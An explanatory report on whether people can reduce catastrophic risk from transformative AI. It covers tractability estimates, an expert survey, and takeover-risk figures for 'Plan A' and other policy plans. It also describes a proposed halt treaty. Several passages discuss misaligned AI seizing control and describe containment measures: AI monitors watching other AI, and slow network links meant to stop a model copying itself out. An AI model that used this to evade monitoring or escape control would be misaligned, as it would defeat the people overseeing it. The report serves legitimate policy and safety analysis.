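# What Individuals and Societies Can Do About Transformative AI, and Whether Helplessness Is the Rational Default

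## The question and what would count as an answer

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies are trying to build it. Some of their researchers fear that it could end in catastrophe, and people who share this fear disagree about whether anyone can do much to prevent it. Some think the technical problem is too hard and the commercial and national rivalries are too strong, so a sensible person should get on with life. Others think useful actions exist but take work to find.

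The question reached a wide public in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its Astra model moments after admitting that it was losing the ability to control or even monitor its own systems, as Bensinger and Seetharaman reported in *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Five days later a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the rival company Anthropic and wrote that both firms were "gambling with our lives". Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the audience for that post at 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon up and gave a personal estimate: a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. The heads of five large AI developers then called for a slowdown, while President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax". (Sceptics dispute the danger itself;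 Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is one of them.)

In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) disclaims any expertise, sees no choice but to believe the people who have it, and asks, "What can we do?" His trainers at the gym dismissed the danger in thirty seconds, on the grounds that there is always a scare. Oliver contrasts their reaction with the paralysis of someone who can think about nothing else. Neither the trainers nor the paralysed person does anything about AI, but the paralysed person believes that the danger is real and that they can't affect it. This is a claim about helplessness, which the trainers don't make because they think the danger is false.

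Anyone who asks Oliver's question tends to get one of two replies. One is that other people will decide what happens. The forum post *How can average people contribute to AI safety?* starts from a passage by the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who describes most people as aware of AI "but powerless", because almost nobody has influence except employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military. The other reply is that ordinary people can help. It comes from people such as Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who in November offered seven projects to readers who cannot switch jobs (Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*). The two replies often answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other.

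### Terms and feared harms

Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Readers kept taking it to mean something smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" that commentators announce every few years. So Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Transformative AI means AI that would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that this change would happen over a much shorter period.

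Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, while superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence would almost certainly be transformative, but AI could transform the world without being superintelligent, for instance by doing most office work cheaply and only about as well as people do it.

In this report, a frontier company is one of the few firms that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the full form that Fortune (2026) describes, the systems design, build and train their successors without humans driving each step. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had reached that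 point, although its own model, Claude, was by then writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. Recursive self-improvement could speed up AI development and leave people less time to act. Joe Benton, another researcher who left Anthropic, told Reuters that at such a pace "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them".

People have different fears about transformative AI. The most discussed is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* ties this fear to recursive self-improvement, since a flaw in how people secure, monitor or shape one system matters far more if that system builds the next. Another fear is misuse. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of AI itself than of people who use it to oppress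 and kill others. A third fear is concentration of power, where a few companies or governments own the systems everyone else depends on, and a fourth is economic displacement, where AI takes over the work people do for a living. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* connects the last two, arguing that as AI automates mental work, income shifts from workers to owners of capital, so if few people own the AI, few receive the income.

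These harms need different remedies, and a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. A perfectly aligned superintelligence that obeys a single company would end the fear of losing control but give that company enormous power. A law that shares out the profits of automation would help displaced workers but do nothing about a misaligned system. So even if despair about one harm is justified, despair about the others may not be. Most arguments for helplessness are about loss of control, where they are strongest.

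### Three things an answer could be

When someone asks what can be done, the answer could be a complete solution that removes all or nearly all of the danger, a programme that lowers the risk substantially, or an action that helps a little.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everybody is 10%. A complete solution would take it close to zero, and a substantial programme might take it to 5%. An action that helps a little might take it from 10% to 9.999%, which nobody would ever notice. But with eight billion people alive, lowering the chance by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation (the reduction multiplied by the number of lives at stake). The example shows only that an effect can be too small to notice and still be worthwhile. Whether real actions have effects of even that size is an open question.

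Here *p* is the risk if nobody does anything more, and *p(a)* is the risk if somebody takes action *a*. "There is no complete solution" then means that no available *a* brings *p(a)* near zero. "Nothing helps" means that *p(a)* is at least as large as *p* for every *a* available to anyone. The second claim is much stronger, and a single action that lowers the risk would refute it. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, as Ralston does in *The Age of Anxiety*. He writes that nobody, including the heads of the frontier companies, can claim that their efforts will be enough, but that all of us can do something.

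In conversation, people confuse whether an action would help with whether it would solve the problem. When a sceptic correctly says that a proposal won't solve the problem, listeners conclude that it won't help. They make the opposite mistake when they hear a campaigner show that some action does a little good and conclude that someone has the problem under control.

Small actions sometimes add up to a complete solution. Oliver spent two years reporting on the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because early programmers had not allowed for the date. Little went wrong, which Oliver attributes to thousands of unnoticed people who had spent two years correcting dates, though many people took it as proof that the alarm had been silly. The comparison with superintelligence is limited, because those programmers knew what a corrected date looked like and each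 correction finished part of the job. Small contributions add up when they push in the same direction, and with superintelligence the right direction is uncertain.

### Who is asking

The answer to "What can be done?" also depends on who would act. An individual, a company, a state and all states together have very different powers, so one of them may be able to solve a problem that another cannot.

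A company that wants the AI race to slow down can stop its own work, but its rivals will carry on. That is why, in 2026, Anthropic called for the AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a *coordinated* slowdown, as *Scientific American* reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. "We cannot stop this" may be true for one chief executive acting alone but false for five acting together.

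A state can do more. Wiblin argues that the US government could halt a domestic race with little difficulty if this were truly its top priority, because only a few thousand experts have the knowledge and a handful of factories make the machines. But a state's laws cannot bind another state, and Trump objects that any slowdown only benefits China. That objection would not apply if all states slowed down together, but no single actor can decide for all of them. Governments would have to reach an agreement and then keep it, and any estimate of what "humanity" can do should account for how difficult that is.

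Larger agents sometimes have the harder task. A translator who loses work to AI can move into a trade that AI has not reached, but a country's office workers cannot all do the same because the trade would not have room for them.

An answerable version of the question is therefore whether a specific agent can lower the risk of a specific harm by taking a specific action, and roughly how much the risk would fall.

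### The case for helplessness

People seldom set out the argument for helplessness in full. Assembled from the things they do say, it has six premises.

1. *Nobody has a plan.* Hubinger, whose job is to work on the problem, wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".
2. *Nobody can stop the race.* Whoever stops loses the lead to somebody who does not.
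3. *Technical work makes no progress.* Alignment research is no nearer to a method that would hold for superintelligence, or it advances more slowly than the systems it is meant to control.
4. *Politics does not respond.* The journalist Claire Berlinski, commenting on *What the Hell Happened This Week?* by Josh of Arc (2026), predicted that September's uproar would have no effect "where it matters", in Congress.
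5. *Nobody can tell help from harm.* Research that makes AI safer may also make it more useful and so speed up the race. A slowdown may hand the lead to a less careful developer.
6. *One person makes no difference.* The few people with influence already have it, and everyone else is watching.

If nobody can tell help from harm, that premise alone is enough to make helplessness rational for everyone. A government that cannot tell whether its policy raises or lowers the risk has no more reason to act than a private citizen. But the premise has to hold for every action, so one action that is clearly good on balance would refute it. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky thought in 2021 that a few such actions existed, though he declined to issue a general call to action.

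The claim that one person makes no difference is also enough by itself to justify helplessness, but only for individuals, not for a minister or a company's board. As the arithmetic above suggests, even a small effect can be worth the effort when the stakes are high, so the claim must show that one person's effect is too small to be worth the trouble even when everyone's survival is at stake.

The lack of a plan means, at most, that there is no complete solution anyone could start carrying out today. People without a plan can still look for one, or gain time for others to look.

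The argument for helplessness needs all three remaining premises. Loss of control becomes less likely if developers build dangerous systems more slowly (or never), or if they build them more safely. An unstoppable race rules out only the first option, and the futility of technical work rules out only the second. The political premise supports the claim about the race, since governments are the most likely to stop it. It also rules out most remedies for displacement and concentrated power, because those remedies depend more on law than on science. Together, the three premises would leave very little to do about any of the harms. "Nobody can stop the race" also has to mean that nobody can slow it by a useful amount, because achieving a useful delay would be a way to help.

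Someone who is 80% sure of each of these three premises should be only about 51% sure of all three if they are independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They are probably linked, since an unresponsive government makes a race harder to stop, and such links raise the joint figure, to 80% at most. But the case for an individual's helplessness also succeeds if the person cannot tell help from harm, or if one person's effect is negligible, as well as if the race, the research and the politics are all hopeless. A government has fewer grounds for claiming helplessness, because "politics does not respond" describes its own conduct rather than an outside obstacle.

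### What a default is

A rational default is what it makes sense to believe and do before specific evidence comes in. Doctors, for example, assume that a new drug does not work until a trial shows that it does, because most candidate drugs fail. If helplessness is the rational default, we should likewise assume that a proposed action on AI will achieve nothing until someone shows otherwise.

People's default beliefs need not determine their default actions. Rescuers looking for a lost hiker believe that each patch of forest is probably empty, and they are right about nearly every patch. They search anyway because the effort is small compared with a life. Similarly, a person could think that most proposals about AI are useless and still put real effort into finding the exceptions.

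People disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Defenders of the pessimistic default say that whoever proposes an action should supply the evidence, because acting takes time and money, can raise false hopes and can backfire. Their opponents answer that the claim of helplessness is itself a sweeping forecast and needs evidence like any other. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends asking of any prediction who makes it, what data support it and who gains if people believe it. Véliz is writing against forecasts of doom, but the same questions also apply to the forecast that nobody can stop the race. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, offers one answer to the last question, arguing that technology leaders promote the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. This is a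 reason not to accept inevitability as a neutral starting point, but it doesn't show that inevitability is false, since a claim can benefit the people who make it and still be true.

The comparison with drugs also fails in one respect, because whether a drug works does not depend on what doctors assume about it. But if enough voters and officials assume that politics cannot respond to AI, they will not press for a response, and the assumption will come true. The premises about politics, and to some extent the one about the race, are partly about what people will do once they have heard the argument. The premise about technical work does not depend on belief in this way, since confidence will not align a superintelligence.

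The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. Somebody who wrongly gives up loses whatever reduction in risk was available, while somebody who wrongly tries has usually just wasted some effort, unless the action made matters worse. That exception is why the argument depends so heavily on the premise about telling help from harm. If a person can rule out serious harm, even a fairly low chance of success may justify trying. How low that chance can be depends on how much of the problem an additional unit of effort removes on average.

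## How tractability is defined and estimated

People who give money to good causes have to choose between very different problems, and many of them use a formula that splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

value per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the value of solving each percent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people solve for each percent by which they increase the resources. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources, so it is high when little money goes to the problem. With the units written out, the product is

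(value ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

and everything cancels except value per dollar. The formula works equally well with hours of work in place of dollars.

Suppose a disease will kill a million people and the world spends $50 million fighting it. If spending 1% more, or $500,000, would solve 0.1% of the problem, it would save 1,000 lives at $500 each. If the world already spent $5 billion, a 1% increase would cost $50 million and each life saved would cost $50,000, even though the disease would be just as deadly and tractable.

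A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so "solving 10% of the problem" has to mean cutting the risk by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. In these terms, "nothing helps" means that tractability is zero or negative for every action anyone could take.

Some critics think the formula is needlessly indirect. Let *f(r)* be the share of the problem solved once people have spent *r* in total, and let *R* be what they have spent so far. An extra dollar is then worth importance times *f′(R)*, the slope of the curve at *R*. The formula splits this slope into the product of tractability, *R f′(R)*, and neglectedness, 1/*R*. The critics would rather estimate the slope directly. Defenders answer that hardly anyone has an intuition about what share of AI safety another $1,000 would solve, while many people can at least guess what would happen if the whole field doubled.

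A more awkward objection is that neglectedness depends on how someone defines a problem. A poor person who receives no aid is an infinitely neglected "problem", but helping that person does no more good than helping an equally poor neighbour. An AI researcher could make a favourite technique look just as neglected by calling it a separate problem.

### Why people count in doublings

People usually estimate tractability per doubling of resources because they often assume logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling solves about the same share of the problem.

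This assumption makes sense when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. If solving it will take somewhere between a thousand and a million researcher-years, that range covers about ten doublings, and someone with no idea how much work is needed might give each doubling a 10% chance of containing the right amount. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then has the same chance of success as going from 500,000 to a million. The last doubling takes about 500 times as much work as the first, so a year of work near the start is about 500 times as likely to solve the problem as a year near the end.

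If each doubling of resources solves a share *k* of the problem, then *R f′(R)* equals *k*/ln 2 for every *R*. Tractability therefore stays constant as a field grows, and neglectedness accounts for all of the diminishing returns.

There is some evidence for this pattern in mathematics. For a long time, people proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially. Because that number doubled at regular intervals, the percentage proved per doubling was also roughly constant.

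### Kwa's hundredfold range

In 2022 Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that most problems differ much less in tractability than people suppose. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would yield 1% per doubling, so reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but large problems that easy are rare because somebody has usually solved them already. Most problems worth considering therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

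Importance can vary more than that. Kwa compares the philosopher Toby Ord's rough estimate of a 0.1% chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's future in the next century with the roughly 30% chance that many alignment researchers gave for transformative AI. So someone who concedes that one cause is 300 times as large as another, but suggests that it may also be 100 times less tractable, is making a very strong claim about tractability. Similarly, a person who thinks that doubling the effort on AI risk would remove only 0.1% of the risk must also accept that a thousand times today's effort would remove about 1%.

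Even the bottom of Kwa's range is not negligible when the stakes are this high. In the earlier example of a 10% chance that everyone dies, doubling the whole field would remove 1% of that risk, saving eight million lives in expectation. Any one contributor, though, supplies only a tiny part of that doubling.

Readers objected that Kwa assumes the conclusion. Kwa does assume that tractability changes little as a problem becomes less neglected, and the narrow range follows from that assumption and a judgement about how hard solvable problems can be. Another dispute was about how much failure should lower an estimate. If a student has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without progress, one side would still give the next 100 hours more than a 1% chance of success, since some trick may turn up. The other side said that a student who has tried every method they know, and cannot learn new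 ones, could reasonably go lower. AI safety researchers are in a better position because they can learn new methods and each generation of AI systems gives them something new to study. Still, years of work without a solution should lower anyone's estimate somewhat.

Kwa gave two very hard goals as examples of what a thousandfold increase could achieve, starting a colony on Mars and proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof fits Kwa's view that problems that seem intractable can be solved when effort multiplies, but it can't confirm the numbers because nobody knows how much AI multiplied the effort. It is also a favourable case because a proof can be checked once it exists, whereas a method for aligning superintelligence might look sound until it fails.

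### The exceptions, and whether AI is one

Kwa allows that some problems are far less tractable than the range suggests. There may be no plan of attack, meaning a known first step that could lead to a solution. Kwa takes this idea from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity, despite the prizes, because they had no plan of attack. A problem may also be unsolvable in theory, as teleportation is if the laws of physics forbid it.

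The remaining exception is that returns may not be logarithmic. Clearing a heap of rubbish from a yard has roughly linear returns, because the hundredth truckload removes as much as the first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose own work on logarithmic returns Kwa cites, replied that the logarithmic model is essentially a prior held in ignorance, to give up once someone understands how a problem is built. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced one, as such a sum could never pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. Early money sometimes matters because it attracts later money. In this case the later money was coming anyway. (Other readers added cluelessness: a problem can also be intractable because nobody can tell which actions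 make it better.)

The case for applying the "no plan of attack" exception to AI is strongest for the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. So even researchers who are among the most pessimistic in the field about technical work don't apply the exception to the whole problem.

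It is an open question whether alignment is solvable in theory. Some campaigners for a ban point out that nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled even in principle, though control hasn't been proved impossible either. A proof of impossibility would still leave people with something to do, because it would be the strongest argument yet against building a superintelligence.

Departures from logarithmic returns seem to me the wrong place to look for total hopelessness, but they could make some kinds of effort worthless.

 

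*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* gives the example of Google's safety plan of April 2025, which fails if any one of at least eight conditions fails. If each of eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, the plan has a 43% chance of working. Raising one condition to 99% lifts that only to 47%, and if one condition is certain to fail, all work on the others is wasted. Adding alternatives raises the chance of success. Part of Google's plan works if either developers can align the AI that will help with later research or misalignment is easy to spot. Two independent routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one works. So the same amount of work may achieve nothing or a great deal, depending on whether it goes into a condition that is already likely to hold or into a second route around a doubtful one.

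Tractability also depends on deadlines. A late vaccine still saves people, but an alignment method is no help after a misaligned superintelligence has taken over. If little time is left, a doubling of resources spread over twenty years is worth much less than the same doubling now.

### What 272 experts expected mitigation to achieve

Estimates of how far effort would actually reduce the risk rest almost entirely on expert judgement. For the largest recent collection of such judgements, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

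The experts rated 24 kinds of risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

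Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe with business as usual, compared with five with pragmatic mitigations. The table shows the mean estimates for some of the worst risks. The last column is calculated from the rounded figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
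| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics (the AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These experts thought some measures would help, but they didn't think ordinary measures would be enough, since they still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the last column as a ranking of tractability. The risks that fell furthest in percentage points were mostly those that started high, and a high figure has more room to fall. The experts may also have been thinking of measures already under way. The study's design cannot separate these explanations from real differences in tractability. Proportional falls partly correct for the starting level, and by that measure the race ranks as the most tractable item in the table, even though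 people often call it unstoppable. But its starting figure has a confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the difference could be noise.

More importantly, nobody specified how much effort "pragmatic" means. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, and different experts probably imagined different policies. Without a figure for effort, tractability in the formula's sense can't be calculated. If one doubling of effort removed 44% of a risk, that would be more than four times Kwa's baseline. If it took four doublings, or sixteen times the effort, the average would be 11% per doubling, which is close to that baseline. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable each risk is or which measures would work.

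The panelists also study AI risks, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The measures they assessed were for companies and governments to take. The experts gave them most of the responsibility for acting and the general public at most a moderate share, so the figures are of little use for estimating what a private citizen could do.

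### Estimates by level of political will

Another way to estimate the effect of effort is to describe several courses of action, from doing almost nothing to an international agreement, and ask how risky each would be. *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, does this. Its six writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest.

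Their plans are ordered roughly by the political will they require. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates for each plan by Eli Lifland, one of the six, assuming that somebody attempts it from early 2029. "Takeover" here means that misaligned AI systems seize control.

| Plan | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens (five authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |
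| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys some time | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: the US sabotages China's programme to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| A: an international deal slows everyone down | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the plans above it in the table. All six writers recommend Plan A, which is a reason for some caution about how well it scores.

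Greenblatt is more optimistic than Lifland about the plans that need little political will. Greenblatt's estimates imply a takeover risk of about 45% under Plan D and about 20% under Plan C. The figures come from different parts of the project and may rest on slightly different assumptions, but taken at face value they imply that one company's decision to slow down for a while would remove more than half of the risk. Lifland's estimates imply that the same step would remove a fifth. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than both, with a risk of 90% under Plan D and roughly 70% under Plan C. Kokotajlo's reasons, given in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, are that progress in a race would be too fast and the systems' work too complex for people to understand.

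The authors nearly agree about the takeover risk under Plan A's slow, verified approach, with every estimate between 19% and 30%, but they disagree widely about how dangerous a race would be. So how much good they expect from political effort depends mostly on how bad they think things will be without it.

Unlike the Delphi study, Lifland's comparison includes amounts of effort, so it allows a rough check against Kwa's range. Plan D involves 200 researcher-years of safety work and Plan A involves a million, which is 5,000 times as much, or a little over 12 doublings. The risk falls from 75% under Plan D to 28% under Plan A, a 63% reduction. Each doubling then removes about 5% of the original risk, which is half of Kwa's baseline and well within the range. This overstates the effect of research, because it attributes the whole improvement to the extra researchers, while Plan A also stretches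 the dangerous period from about one year to six and makes nearly all AI research public. It also isn't independent evidence for logarithmic returns, because Lifland's numbers are guesses and may already assume them.

The table gives the risk of takeover once a plan is in operation, but a campaigner outside government can only make a plan more likely. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk of takeover by just under half a percentage point (0.01 × 47). Lifland's comparison does not estimate how much effort or money that shift would take.

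How tractable a plan is depends partly on whether it has to succeed completely. Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. That would make political effort resemble Google's list of conditions, with nothing gained until everything is in place. Greenblatt disagrees in a comment that thezvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calling the plan unlikely to happen but "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even without the rest.

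## Whether anyone has a plan

Lifland's estimates compare what would happen if somebody carried out each of several plans, so they depend on those plans existing. Several people who know the field well say there are no plans. For the question of helplessness, someone has a plan if they can name who should act, what those people should do first and next, and why the steps would lower the risk. It still counts as a plan if other experts dislike it or nobody powerful has adopted it.

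### The people who say there isn't one

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky finished a series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He ended the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of the usual call to action, because he was too unsure which actions would help and which would harm. He compared humanity to passengers on a plane racing down a runway who don't know why it is moving so fast or what comes next. He advised readers to learn about AI and relevant policy, steer their careers towards the subject when they could, get to know others who shared their concern, and do the few things that were clearly good. They could also fill in a form so that he could find people with particular skills later.

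This is advice on preparing for a plan that somebody may produce later. It suited 2021, when Karnofsky's middle estimate put transformative AI nearly forty years away. He has since drawn up a list of concrete projects. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. Anyone who accepts that date has little time left to prepare.

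Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. At a conference that month he said he wished he had a simple solution but did not, and that it wasn't clear there was one. He has since urged AI companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety. In 2025 he suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people less intelligent than themselves. Later that year he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for it. Nobody knows how to build the maternal instincts, so Hinton's 2023 remark still holds. It was only about simple solutions, though, and a complicated plan could still exist.

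In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the narrower claim that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan to stop AI from gradually reducing people's influence, a danger that involves no sudden takeover. States and companies take some account of what people want because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence. The changes also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to please voters, who then find it harder to win laws that protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues did suggest first steps, such as measuring how much influence people still have and limiting the part that AI plays in important decisions. Of all the claims that there is no plan, theirs seems the best founded,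 because people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy in 2025, says bluntly in *New Sages Unrivalled* that there is "ultimately, no plan" for the era to come. He finds this less alarming than most people would, because America "has always winged it". His example is the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He writes that weeks beforehand the future founders had little idea what the constitution should contain, and that they relied on principles, knowledge, wisdom and nerve.

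The example doesn't support Ball as well as he thinks. James Madison had spent that spring studying why earlier confederations had failed, and Virginia's delegates presented fifteen resolutions built on his ideas within days of the convention's opening. The delegates improvised a great deal, but they started from a draft. Americans could also replace a constitution that worked badly, as the delegates were there to do with the first one. People may not get a second attempt after a misaligned superintelligence takes control.

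### Plan A

Scott Alexander opens Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by complaining that nobody has a plan in case AI "turns out to be real". He then describes Plan A, parts of which he wrote. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a year-by-year story in *AI 2040* because the group thinks most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write down in detail how they would succeed.

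In the story, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few firms can design and a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the data centres that house most of them, some of which use as much power as a small city. The authors think the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go to licensed sites where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

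With that in place, the two governments let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together. Companies have to publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, though customers' conversations stay private. This lets rivals catch up and makes it hard for any company or government to hide a dangerous project. In the mid-2030s everyone stops at systems about as capable as the best human experts and puts those systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. Superintelligence follows in 2040. If the deal collapses before then, the plan is to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so that nobody can restart the race with ten or a hundred times the computing power.

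The authors assumed America would show good judgement but tried to make everyone else behave realistically. They expect China to agree to a deal because it has its own fears about AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would appeal to it. This second motive would disappear if China caught up before 2029. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post found the American side less believable. The reader argued that politicians treat AI and China as separate problems, and that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal might take over the AI companies instead.

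Plan A also depends on containing human-level AI systems whose aims nobody has verified. Other AI systems monitor them, the network connections are so slow that smuggling out a copy would take decades, and testers constantly attack the defences. Alexander accepts that none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the pause has to come first. The contained systems then have to solve alignment, and the pause continues if they can't. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster could plausibly do it in a few years.

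Alexander thinks the deal can't go on for ever, because agreements between rivals rarely last. Russia suspended the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. Meanwhile, whoever hid the remaining 1.5% of the chips would be training a secret AI on them, though the authors calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. As chips and algorithms improve, inspectors would eventually have to look for a few machines in a university basement instead of a data centre. Some critics think the plan makes this problem worse, because anyone outside the deal can read the published research and may find an algorithm that needs little hardware. Its defenders reply that companies have less reason to look for new algorithms if they must give them away.

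Plan A also does not fully address the worry about gradual disempowerment. It spreads AI among many companies and countries, which helps, but by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans in the story have paid work. Most of the others rely on a "citizens' dividend", and since employers no longer need them, they would have to defend that income by voting.

The authors changed the order of the plan within a month of publishing it. In August Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that the US might regulate its own companies first and bring China in afterwards. They offered four options, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

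- The government temporarily forbids companies to improve their best models, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies must use a minimum share of their computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and another for safety research that they publish (perhaps 25%), which would leave 5% for everything else.
- Companies may use a model for AI research only some months after its training ends, perhaps nine.
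- Outside assessors enforce a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best of these if regulators do it well, but also the easiest for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. (A company that spent a whole year at the example limit would run a risk of about 11%.)

### A halt by treaty

Four researchers at MIRI want to stop much earlier than Plan A would. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, nobody should build one until researchers have found out how, which could take decades. They have written the full text of a treaty to prevent anyone from building one before then.

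The US and China would lead the coalition through a joint council, and other countries would join out of conviction, for the benefits, or under the threat of sanctions. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a model like it again, although people could keep using existing models. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

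The treaty would also ban much research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no way around it. Researchers have been improving algorithms so quickly that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it provided about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

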